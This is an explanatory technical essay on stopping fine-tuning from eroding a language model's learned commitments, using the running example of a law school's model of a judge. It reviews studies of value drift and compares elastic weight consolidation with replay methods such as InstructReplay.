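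A new style of answering can also look like a change of view. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from the coasts, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal, but both changed in much the same way, without a consistent political lean. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of nine political questions, while the trained copies spread theirs widely.

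The southern copy sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9. When asked why, it occasionally defended the rating, but at other times it replied, "My response should have been a 9". Terry suggests that the training either taught the models to state opinions, which the original tends to deny having, or made them less coherent. Either could also raise a Dark Triad score. The personality probes are yes-or-no questions, so a model that starts with a low score and becomes less certain will drift towards one half, which counts as a darker personality.

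A model's answers can also change while its internal representation of a view stays intact. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports that the training that made Llama 3.1 8B an assistant left its internal representation of partisan politics in place but cut the link from that representation to its answers. People who consult a drifted model of the judge get the wrong ruling whether the judge's view is gone or only suppressed, but an engineer repairing the model would want to know which.

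### Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

Graham and colleagues varied tone as well as slant. When they rewrote the economics answers in an assistant's usual chatty voice, keeping the content, the political shift shrank. In another run, they trained on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58, so tone matters even when the facts are right. They also included questions whose answers should not change, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Those answers barely changed, which is evidence against training having disturbed the model's answers in general.

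The law school could borrow these designs by training several copies of the judge's model and putting the same reference set to each:

| What the copies learn from | What a difference in their answers about executions would suggest |
|---|---|
| The tax rules as told by a taxpayers' lobby, or by a public-sector union | Attitudes in the texts |
| One explanation of the rules, written as a bare list or in full paragraphs | Answering style |
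| The tax rules, or an equally long text on chess openings | Something particular to tax, beyond the effect of more training |
| The same text with a different random seed | Chance |

The school should also count refusals separately from balanced answers and ask the model for its reasons after each verdict. It should compare answer lengths, since a model trained on bare facts may give shorter answers that omit the qualifications characteristic of the judge.

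### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues report drift after training on only 500 mathematics problems, while Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly found none until the training was far longer. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues trained only small adapters. One of the two models with published drift figures was very small, and it drifted most. The studies also used very different measures, and a model may well come to sound more traditional without becoming more psychopathic. The adapter study deserves more weight for small amounts of neutral material, because it reports confidence intervals and compares many amounts of training.

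Training length alone can't explain the whole pattern, because 200 slanted economics answers changed GPT-4.1's responses on many subjects. The content of the texts seems to matter more than their number, at least at this scale. Bhatia and colleagues used over 250,000 WildChat examples, but most of the change came early, which also suggests this.

None of these studies tested a model of a real person. They used general assistants or raw models being trained into assistants, and the values involved were broad leanings that no individual had endorsed. A personal commitment may be easier to dislodge than an assistant's habits, which come from an enormous amount of training. The judge's "never" may rest on a few dozen passages in the original corpus, and the base model may favor the opposite.

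On the other hand, a guide to new tax rules might be 40,000 tokens long, within the range where Vennemeyer and colleagues found little effect. One plainly written lesson, taught through an adapter, would most likely leave the judge's view of executions unchanged. This is much less certain if the source is slanted, or if the school teaches a new lesson every month for ten years.

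## Can elastic weight consolidation hold the commitments in place?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a training penalty that can protect a commitment only as well as it estimates which weights the commitment depends on. The usual estimate favours whatever the person wrote most often. In language models, EWC reduces forgetting somewhat when researchers tune it well. The experiments described below measured abilities such as classifying news or playing video games, so the conclusions about the judge are inferences.

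### From the corpus to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They took the idea from neuroscience: when a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow stronger and then resist change, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase them. EWC in effect ties each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to what the network has already learned. This can work because a large network can do the same job with many different settings of its weights, so a setting that also handles the new material probably exists near the old one.

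The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the school wants the weights θ that are most probable given both the judge's corpus and the new facts. If the two sets of texts are independent once the weights are fixed, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{corpus}, \text{new}) = \log p(\text{new} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \text{corpus}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the new facts with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after the corpus, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after the model has learned from the judge's writings. It serves as the prior for the new facts. This term contains everything the corpus can contribute, so a school that knew it exactly would no longer need the corpus.

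Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the finished model's weights, θ\*. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so what matters nearby is the curvature, or how sharply the plausibility falls as the weights move away. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{corpus}) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)(\theta_j - \theta^*_j)$$

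*H* contains a number for every pair of weights. A model with 8 billion weights would need 64 billion billion of them, so EWC keeps only the numbers that pair a weight with itself and estimates those with the Fisher information, *F*. Reversing the signs to get a loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

𝓛_new is the ordinary loss on the new facts, θ_i is the current value of weight number *i*, θ\*_i is its value when the school finished the model, and F_i is the weight's estimated importance. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If the loss and *F* are both averages per example, λ should in theory equal the number of corpus examples divided by the number of new ones, so 50,000 old passages and 500 new ones would give 100. In practice, researchers choose λ by trial and error.

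To estimate *F*, the school runs the finished model over the corpus without updating it. For each passage it computes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's actual words, squares every entry, and averages over all *n* passages:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \quad \text{at } \theta = \theta^*$$

A weight gets a high *F* if a small change to it would noticeably change the model's predictions. Strictly, this *F* is the empirical Fisher, because it is computed from the judge's words. The true Fisher information uses words drawn from the model's own predictions instead, and it matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum. Most software uses the empirical version because it takes less computation.

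### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, which stood at 0 when the school finished it. A new lesson has the loss ½(θ − 1)², so the model would learn it best by moving the weight to 1. With λ = 10, the total loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{10}{2} F \theta^2$$

Its slope is (θ − 1) + 10*F*θ, and training settles where the slope is zero:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + 10F}$$

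If *F* is 1, the weight settles at 0.09, so the lesson hardly moves it. If *F* is 0.01, it settles at 0.91, most of the way to the new value.

If both values of *F* are right, the damage to the old text, ½*F*θ², is about 0.004 nats in either case. The weight with the lower *F* moves ten times as far, but moving it a given distance does a hundredth of the damage. If *F* is estimated at 0.01 but is really 1, the weight still moves to 0.91, and the damage is 0.41 nats, a hundred times the predicted amount. If that loss fell on the word "never", its probability would drop from 0.9 to about 0.6.

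Penalizing changes to every weight equally would avoid relying on *F*, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that it doesn't work well. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then scrambled the pixels in a new fixed pattern for each further task. The uniform penalty preserved the first task fairly well but left the network little room to learn the second, while EWC let it do both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. The agents learned several games with EWC but never more than one without it, though they also kept recent play in memory and had a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiment in a paper with the same title, and likewise found much less forgetting with EWC but slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

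### What an average over the corpus misses

Because *F* is an average over the corpus, EWC treats a weight as important if it helps predict the judge's prose, and very little of that prose states a commitment. Suppose the corpus has 2 million tokens and the judge writes "never" about executions twice. One weight matters only for those two tokens, with a squared gradient of 1 each time, so its *F* is one millionth. Another weight helps place commas. Its squared gradient is only 0.01, but it matters for every tenth token, so its *F* is one thousandth. EWC would penalize a change to the comma weight a thousand times more than an equal change to the weight that supports the judge's view of executions.

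A real network would probably be less lopsided, because the weights behind "never" presumably also help to predict the judge's other remarks about punishment and the state, and those passages would raise their *F*. But the general problem is real. Wiest (2026) warns in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that a single average can hide sensitivity confined to a subset of inputs.

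Elastic weight consolidation can also protect a claim too strongly because the claim appears often. If the judge defended the power plant in thirty letters and called it the cheapest option in each, the weights behind that claim will have a high *F*. The school would then find it hard to teach the model the plant report, although learning the tax rules could still shift the model's answer about executions.

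The obvious remedy is to compute *F* on questions about the judge's commitments, using the judge's own answers, and add the result to the corpus estimate with a heavy weighting. "Never" would then be a substantial part of the data. The school could also compare this *F* with one computed on the tax rules, to see before the lesson whether it depends on the same weights as the commitments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared their digit tasks this way and found that very different tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared the layers near the output.

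The weakness is that somebody has to list the commitments. If the school forgets to ask about secret trials, the judge's view of them gets only the protection the corpus average provides. The questions should also be worded in several ways and differ from those in the reference set. Otherwise the school will protect the model's answers to its own test questions and learn little about how the model answers anyone else's.

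### Weights that change together

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can obstruct harmless changes and also let through coordinated ones that alter the answer. Suppose the answer on executions depends on the sum of two weights. If training raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the answer stays the same, but EWC penalizes both changes. If training raises both by 1, the sum changes by 2, so an accurate penalty would be proportional to 2², or 4, while EWC's is proportional to 1² + 1², or 2. With a thousand weights moving together, EWC's penalty would be a thousand times too small.

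Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the error from this simplification in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and made it small enough that they could store the full matrix. The error from keeping only the diagonal was close to 1.0, the same as from replacing the whole matrix with zeros. Their alternative stores the one direction in which most of the gradients point and needs no more computing resources than the diagonal. It relies on the way diffusion models learn to remove noise, so it may not suit a language model trained on a judge's writings about many subjects.

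### Why firmly held answers get little protection

Another difficulty with computing *F* on the commitments is that EWC protects the judge's position less when the model is more confident in it. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) analyses this problem. In a network's last layer, the gradient is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right answer, and the empirical Fisher squares that gap. If the model answers "never" with probability 0.5, the squared gap is 0.25. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller.

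Wiest points out that later training can make the model forget a confident answer, although giving that answer less protection is consistent with the mathematics of EWC. A small change in the weights will hardly affect the answer, but a long series of lessons could take the weights further from θ\*. *F* is measured at θ\*, and a loss that is flat there may rise steeply further away.

Liu and Chang's repair, called logits reversal, reverses the sign of every logit only while the software measures importance. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a model choosing between two answers gave the right one a probability of 0.99, reversal lowers it to 0.01, and the squared gap between that probability and 1 rises from 0.0001 to 0.98.

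This helped a great deal with images. In one test, a network learned 50 classes of pictures and then another 50 in five batches. Its final accuracy was 14.6% with ordinary EWC and 50.2% with the repair. Liu and Chang also tested a model that handles both pictures and text, training it on four tasks in turn. One task was to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, where guessing gives 50%. After the last task, accuracy on those statements had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, but only from 72.8% to 66.5% with the repair. The repair cut the loss from 90.66% to 27.48% of what the model had gained by learning the task. The model learned new tasks about equally well with or without the repair, but even with it, the model lost half of what it had learned on the first task.

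The repair shows no such benefit in Wiest's tests on language. Qwen2.5-3B learned three text tasks in turn, one of which was to tell whether a Federal Reserve statement leans towards higher interest rates. The final score was 0.597 with either version of EWC. One possible reason is that logits reversal makes all confidently predicted tokens count about equally, so commas, which are far more common than statements about executions, still count for more in total.

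Using the true Fisher information may be a simpler improvement. With two possible answers, it replaces the squared gap (1 − *p*)² with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. When *p* is 0.99, this makes the importance 99 times larger. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the true and empirical Fisher on images. The true Fisher, estimated from 500 examples, gave 88.3% accuracy against 87.9% for the empirical one, a difference that could be chance. It worked best with a λ one hundredth as large as the empirical Fisher's. Training took about 14 minutes per task, up from 11.

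### Deciding first what to preserve

Wiest starts from a question that the usual derivation of EWC skips: what should new training leave unchanged? In his formulation, Continual Learning as an Optimization Constraint (CLOC), the trainer first chooses a quantity *q* that depends on the weights. In the simplest case, the task is then to

$$\text{minimize } \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(\theta) = q(\theta^*)$$

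Checking this constraint exactly throughout training would require the old data, so Wiest replaces it with a penalty on the squared change in *q*. For small movements that change is roughly the gradient of *q*, written *g*, times the movement of the weights. Squaring this, averaging over the old examples and dropping the pairs of different weights gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \overline{g_i^2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

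where the bar denotes the average. If *q* is the model's loss on each old passage, this is exactly EWC with the empirical Fisher. So ordinary EWC tries to keep the loss on every passage of the corpus the same, and it protects the judge's views only to the extent that they affect that loss.

The school could choose a *q* closer to what it cares about, such as the log-odds of "never" against "sometimes" on each question about a commitment, because Wiest's algebra allows any quantity with a gradient. With one-word answers, the log-odds are the difference between two logits, and their gradient doesn't shrink just because the model has become confident. The school could also leave the plant out of *q*. This application is an inference from the mathematics. Wiest warns that a badly chosen *q* protects the wrong behaviour even if the penalty is accurate, and somebody still has to draw up the list.

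Improved EWC, the version Wiest tested, doesn't need such a list. It divides each old example's contribution by the squared size of its gap plus a small constant, so confident and hesitant predictions count about equally. Because of the constant, almost perfectly learned examples still get little protection. On a held-out image test with ten orderings of the classes, its final accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher than EWC's (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1). On held-out language tasks, the two methods performed about the same.

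Another variant gives extra weight to examples whose gradients point in unusual directions. In the Qwen2.5-3B runs, it raised the score from EWC's 0.597 to 0.627 and cut forgetting from 0.076 to 0.005. This might help preserve a view the judge stated only twice, since a rare kind of passage may well have an unusual gradient. But the variant could also give extra weight to misprints, and Wiest reports these figures for the best-performing settings, which makes them look better than they would on new data.

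Misprints are a problem for ordinary EWC too. Wiest trained a small network on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong, and those examples supplied 78% of the total importance. With the improved method, they supplied 5%. Badly scanned letters could have a similar effect on the judge's model, because the model gives garbled words low probability, which produces large gradients. The school should clean the corpus before computing *F*.

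### How well does it work on language models?

Zheng and colleagues combined EWC with an adapter in a method called EWC-LoRA. A LoRA adapter represents the change to a large matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that training adjusts far fewer numbers. It would be natural to compute a separate *F* for each thin matrix, but every entry in the change depends on both of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute the importance of the entries in the full product and penalize those:

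$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(AB)_i^2$$

After each task, the software merges the change into the model, adds the new importance estimates to a running total, and can delete the data.

On an image test with ten tasks, the model kept 87.6% of its peak accuracy on old tasks with a plain adapter, 94.2% with two separate penalties and 94.5% with EWC-LoRA, which penalizes the product. Its accuracy on new tasks, relative to a model trained on each task alone, was 98.9% with the plain adapter, 96.5% with separate penalties and 98.0% with EWC-LoRA. Compared with separate penalties, penalizing the product mainly helped the model keep learning.

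The language test used five text classification datasets, such as news stories and product reviews. LLaMA-3.2-1B reached an average accuracy of 63.1% with EWC-LoRA, compared with 60.3% and 60.0% with two other adapter methods that limit forgetting. T5-large reached 76.4% with EWC-LoRA and 75.0% with the one other method tested. These are modest gains on small models. The test also didn't include an adapter without protection against forgetting, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the EWC penalty prevented.

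Larger models give a less encouraging picture. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught four models with 7 to 9 billion weights eight tasks in three different orders. Their own method, SVC, splits each weight matrix into channels that connect one direction in the input to one in the output. It fully trains only the channels that would help the new task at little cost to general text. Averaged over the twelve runs, some of their results are:

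| Method | Final score on the eight tasks | Change on earlier tasks, in points | Score on a separate maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 32.4 | −13.0 | 7.7% |
| EWC on all weights | 34.7 | −9.6 | 7.8% |
| Plain adapter | 46.0 | −5.7 | 42.7% |
| SVC | 52.0 | −0.7 | 58.3% |

Elastic weight consolidation did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the eight tasks, though more than half of the improvement comes from a single run, and it did not help with general mathematics. A plain adapter trained without any penalty did far better.

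The comparison may be unfair to EWC, however. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and report no tuning, while Zheng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 10 billion and got good results at 10 million. The best value depends on the model and on the scale of *F*, so the two settings aren't directly comparable, but a λ of 0.5 may have imposed almost no penalty. EWC also computed importance on the earlier tasks in the series, so its penalty would do little to protect mathematical skills from the original training. Likewise, if the law school computes *F* on the judge's corpus, EWC would protect the parameters that matter for the judge's texts, but the base model's other abilities could still decline.

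Wiest's runs give a better idea of what tuned EWC can do. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut forgetting from 0.114 to 0.076 and raised the final score from 0.576 to 0.597. That is a useful improvement, but about two thirds of the forgetting remained. Commitments may not behave like those tasks, but if they did, a school relying on EWC alone would still see considerable drift.

### Costs, and what the school need not keep

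The school has to choose λ without much guidance. It could train several copies of the model on the tax rules, each with a λ ten times larger than the last, and keep the one with the smallest λ that preserves the commitments. It needs a second set of questions to make this choice, because the reference set would no longer be a fair test if it had been used to choose λ. Increasing stability usually reduces plasticity somewhat. On a harder image test, EWC-LoRA raised stability from 78.6% to 95.6% but lowered plasticity from 99.6% to 93.2%.

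Ordinary EWC also needs memory to store *F* and θ\*, each as large as the model itself. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the model, *F* and θ\* together take 48 gigabytes, before counting what training requires. Using an adapter reduces the extra memory because the frozen old model is already loaded. Zheng and colleagues measured about 24 gigabytes for EWC-LoRA on an image model, compared with 18 for a plain adapter, with almost the same training time.

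Resistance to wanted corrections is harder to fix. If the weight behind "the plant is the cheapest option" has an *F* of 1 in the one-weight example, the plant report moves it only 9% of the way. Training for longer doesn't help, because the lesson and the penalty balance at that point. Lowering λ for this one lesson would let the model learn the report, but it would loosen the commitments too. It would be better to compute a separate *F* for each subject while the corpus is still available. The school could then leave out the penalty for energy costs when the report arrives. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that separate penalties can also be added into one. This saves space, but the school can't later remove one subject from the sum, and penalties that build up over many updates cause other problems.

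EWC's main advantage is that the school doesn't have to keep the corpus. A judge's letters may discuss colleagues, litigants and family, and the judge might agree to a model but not to a permanent archive. Once the school has computed *F*, it can delete the letters and keep using the penalty, whereas replay needs the original texts or some substitute for them. Deletion doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model may have memorized passages. Deletion also means the school can't go back to the judge's own words to protect a commitment it later notices it failed to list.

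## What does replaying the person's own writings protect?

Replay, which mixes earlier material into new training, mainly protects the kinds of questions and answers in that material. In tests on language models, it has prevented far more forgetting than EWC. Those tests measured factual recall and general abilities, so the conclusions about the judge's commitments are again inferences.

### The replay loss

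To use replay, the school adds a second loss to the loss on the new facts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

λ sets the strength of the protection, as in EWC. In the simplest version, the trainer takes passages from the original corpus and computes the ordinary loss on the judge's words, as the school did when it first built the model.

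If the letters are gone, the model's own answers can replace them. Before the lesson, the school freezes a copy of the model, asks it a list of questions and saves the answers. The school then mixes these answers into the lesson and trains the model on them with the ordinary loss.

A saved answer records only the words that the old model happened to pick. The school can preserve more of the old model's behaviour by matching its full output probabilities at every position *h* in the saved text:

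$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \operatorname{average}_{h}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

This is the same KL divergence that can measure drift after an update, but here it serves as a training target.

Training on the old model's saved words has the same average effect as training on its full probabilities, but is noisier. Suppose the old model answers "never" with probability 0.9 and "sometimes" with probability 0.1. At the start of the lesson the new model agrees with the old one, so matching probabilities exerts no push. Training on a saved "never" pushes the score of "never" up in proportion to 0.1, and training on a saved "sometimes" pushes that score down in proportion to 0.9. The old model writes "never" nine times as often, so these pushes cancel on average, but their variation from one saved word to the next adds noise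 to training.

The judge's own words pull the model towards what the judge wrote, even where the finished model had it wrong.

### What a 10% share of old answers does

Suppose that 10% of the training examples for one question give the old answer and 90% give the new one. If the model gives the old answer with probability *p*, its average loss on that question is

$$-0.1 \log p - 0.9 \log (1-p)$$

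The slope of the loss is zero where 0.1/*p* equals 0.9/(1 − *p*), at *p* = 0.1. The loss there is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 at *p* = 0.5, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A model trained until the loss stops falling will therefore give the old answer one time in ten.

That would be bad in the power plant case, because the model should completely stop calling the plant the cheapest option. It would be far worse in the executions case, where the share of "never" answers should stay near 100%.

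But the tax rules don't cover executions. If only the replayed examples include a question about executions, and all of them answer "never", the loss on that question is lowest when the model always answers "never". This holds even if replay makes up only 10% of the training. The small share weakens the training signal towards "never", but training still favours the same answer as long as some setting of the weights can fit both the tax rules and the old answer.

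A model can accumulate lessons that don't conflict. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model that learned three compatible writing-style preferences, one after another, over 1,500 interactions. The earlier preferences stayed strong as it learned the later ones. Style preferences are easier to combine than opinions, though.

### Do penalties only delay forgetting?

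*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, ICML, 2026) presents a theory in which a penalty such as EWC changes only how fast a model forgets old facts, while replay changes where the model ends up after training.

The theory describes a much simpler network than a real language model. Every fact consists of a subject, a relation and a single-token object, such as a person, "studied" and "mathematics". The network has one layer and a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier word gets. A table of numbers stores how strongly each token supports each possible answer. Wang and colleagues assume that training changes this table much faster than the attention, so they treat the attention as fixed. They also use a linear approximation of the training steps.

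Without protection, the new data alone determine where the table ends up, whatever it contained before. Replay changes the target. If α is the share of new data, the answers associated with a token *s* end up in the proportions

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{old frequencies for } s \;+\; \alpha \times \text{new frequencies for } s$$

The 10% example also applies to individual words. The word "state" occurs in both the tax rules and the judge's remarks on executions, so training this simple network on the rules could disturb what it had learned from the remarks unless replay kept reinforcing the old associations.

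The equation for a penalty also contains a term that limits the end point, but its size depends on the least important of the numbers attached to a token. Old knowledge therefore survives only if all those numbers are important. Wang and colleagues argue that they won't all be important when a language model learns facts, because it has so many weights relative to the knowledge it stores.

The one-weight EWC example came out differently because it met that condition. The model had only one weight, and that weight was important. With λ = 10 and *F* = 1, the penalty moved the end point from 1, where the lesson alone would have taken the weight, to 0.09. With an *F* of 0.0001, the weight would have settled at 0.999, so the penalty would have had almost no effect.

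A larger model may lose an answer if the penalty leaves even one number unprotected. Suppose the model has one score for "never" and another for "sometimes", and the penalty freezes only the first. Training can then raise the score for "sometimes" until the probability of "never" is close to zero. The claim that penalties change only the speed of forgetting is therefore only approximately true of penalties with such gaps, and it isn't true of every penalty.

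The experiments support the practical side of the theory. Wang and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on those of 20,000 new people. With no protection, Qwen2.5-0.5B afterwards got the first token right for 25.2% of the old facts. With the EWC penalty at three strengths, it got between 12.6% and 23.2%. The penalty also cut the share of new facts that the model could reproduce exactly from 65.2% to 39.7% or less, so it was not simply too weak. But the researchers stopped training once the model had learned most of the new facts, so these figures don't directly test the claim about where training ends.

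Replay did much better. When 10% of the training data was old biographies, one per person, the model got 94.2% of the old facts right. When the same amount of replay covered half the people twice, the figure fell to 82.8%, so covering more people mattered more than repetition.

If the model did as well on the people covered in that second run as it did in the first, it still got about 71% right for those left out, compared with 25.2% without replay. Replay can apparently protect related facts that it doesn't include. This is encouraging for a school that can't list all of the judge's commitments, although biographies resemble one another much more than moral views do.

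### InstructReplay

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) ran an experiment close to the school's problem. They wanted to teach a model new facts through questions and answers without damaging its other behaviour.

The experiments used three models with 3 to 4 billion weights (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) and two subjects: energy and engineering, and biomedical research published between May and August 2026, after the models' release. This gave six combinations, each with 9,600 training questions. Another 512 questions tested the same facts in new wording, and three other language models judged the answers.

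Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models the facts, but the training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything that briefly. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which also broke the lowercase instruction.

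Scores on the four tests that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.4, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, so the model didn't have to write anything. A school that checked only the probability of "never" could likewise miss that the judge's careful rulings had shrunk to one sentence.

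InstructReplay prevents most of this damage. Before the lesson, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions covering mathematics, code, translation and other tasks. During the lesson, the trainer teaches the updated model to match the original's full output probabilities on those answers, with as many replayed texts as new ones and a λ of 0.25.

The results below are averages over the six combinations, in percentage points. General decline is the average drop on five tests, counting a gain on any test as zero.

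| Method | How it differs from ordinary fine-tuning | Gain on new facts | General decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | Trains only an adapter | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-Rewrite | The original model rewrites the training answers | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| SDFT | The model practises on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the right one | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| DFT | Words the model already finds likely count for more | 2.9 | 30.6 |
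| RAFT | Uses refined answers and guidance from the original model | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Domain-KL | Matches the original model's probabilities on the answers about new facts | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| InstructReplay | Matches them on the original model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

InstructReplay had the best balance of learning and forgetting in all six combinations. Its lead over the strongest competitor in each was statistically clear for the three biomedical combinations but not for the three on energy and engineering. Shi and colleagues also trained InstructReplay and its two closest competitors three times each, and InstructReplay won 35 of the 36 comparisons.

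λ was chosen using two of the six combinations, so the other four are a fairer test, and on those the method led by at least 5 points. Raising λ to 4 slightly reduced Qwen3's forgetting, but it also reduced what the model had learned about energy and engineering by a quarter.

The models were small, training lasted only 300 steps, and the five tests covered largely the same skills as the replayed instructions. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the method preserves safety behaviour or a person's convictions.

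### Why the choice of text matters so much

Shi and colleagues also changed what they replayed while keeping λ and the number of steps the same:

| What the trainer replays | Change on IFEval | General decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The answers about new facts, matching probabilities | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Free text by the original model, written without a question | −14.2 | 9.2 |
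| General instructions with answers from the dataset | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| The same instructions with the model's own answers, as saved words | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| The same instructions and answers, matching probabilities | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The mathematics explains much of this. At each position in a replayed text, the push on the model's scores equals the difference between the new and old probabilities. At positions outside the replayed text there is no direct push, and replay can help there only because the answers share weights. Protecting short answers about new drugs therefore does little for the way a model writes a letter. (That run also protected only about a tenth as many positions as the others.)

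Near the starting point, matching probabilities behaves like EWC with the true Fisher information, measured on the replayed texts. But it resists coordinated changes to several weights, which EWC can miss because it treats each weight separately. It also measures the actual change in the answer instead of relying on importance estimates from before the lesson.

This helps with confident answers. If the probability of "never" falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.46 nats. EWC's formula relies on the curvature at the starting point, which gives an estimate of only about 0.09 nats for the same change. Replay would therefore resist a large shift in a firm conviction much more strongly than EWC would, if the school had replayed a question about it.

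Who wrote the replayed answers also seems to matter. When the trainer used saved words, the models forgot 3.1 points with their own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. A likely reason is that unfamiliar answers teach the model another style, which moves it further from the original. The gap was widest for Phi-4-mini on biomedicine, at 7.7 points, but for Qwen3 on the same subject, the dataset's answers caused slightly less forgetting than its own. Full probabilities had a small advantage over saved words, but it wasn't statistically clear in any of the six combinations.

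### When a model's own text is enough

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tried replay without any stored examples or questions. They taught a tiny model four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier ones. When these examples were mixed into the training data, the model showed no measurable forgetting, whereas ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks.

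A larger model, with 205 million weights, learned mathematical text after training on general web pages. Training it to match its old probabilities caused the least forgetting, and generated text worked about as well as the real web pages. An adapter without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, whereas adapters forgot less in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

Marek and colleagues then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They gave the frozen copy only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as a report of a clinical trial and a retelling of Cinderella. Training the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities on these passages almost eliminated forgetting, and so did matching them on text taken from another model's training data. But training on that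 second set of text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn another unfamiliar body of text.

Shi and colleagues found this kind of free text much less effective. The difference probably comes partly from what each team measured. Marek and colleagues tested the Llama model on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, while most of the losses in the InstructReplay study were in written answers. The training settings also differed. The judge's commitments appear in written answers, so the InstructReplay result is the better guide for the school.

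Replay can still fail if the model has no room for new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained two models with 6 million weights each on English and some Spanish, then gave both more Spanish. The model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, but the one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English.

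A single lesson should take up little of a model's capacity. A model with 8 billion weights can store at least 16 billion bits, and a 40,000-token guide to the tax rules probably contains little more than 100,000 bits. This is a rough estimate, and except for the Llama test, the models in this study had at most 205 million weights.

Lower learning rates also caused less forgetting, but the models took longer to learn the new material. With replay, the models could train at a higher rate without much extra forgetting, which saved time.

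### Replaying the judge

Replaying the judge's essays and lectures, the simplest plan, may preserve the judge's prose without preserving the model's answers to questions. Continuing an essay is different from answering "May the state ever execute anyone?" in a conversation, and replaying free text protected answers to instructions poorly. Similarly, the adapters that fitted people's web pages did not answer more like those people. The school should therefore turn some of the corpus into questions, with answers in the judge's own words.

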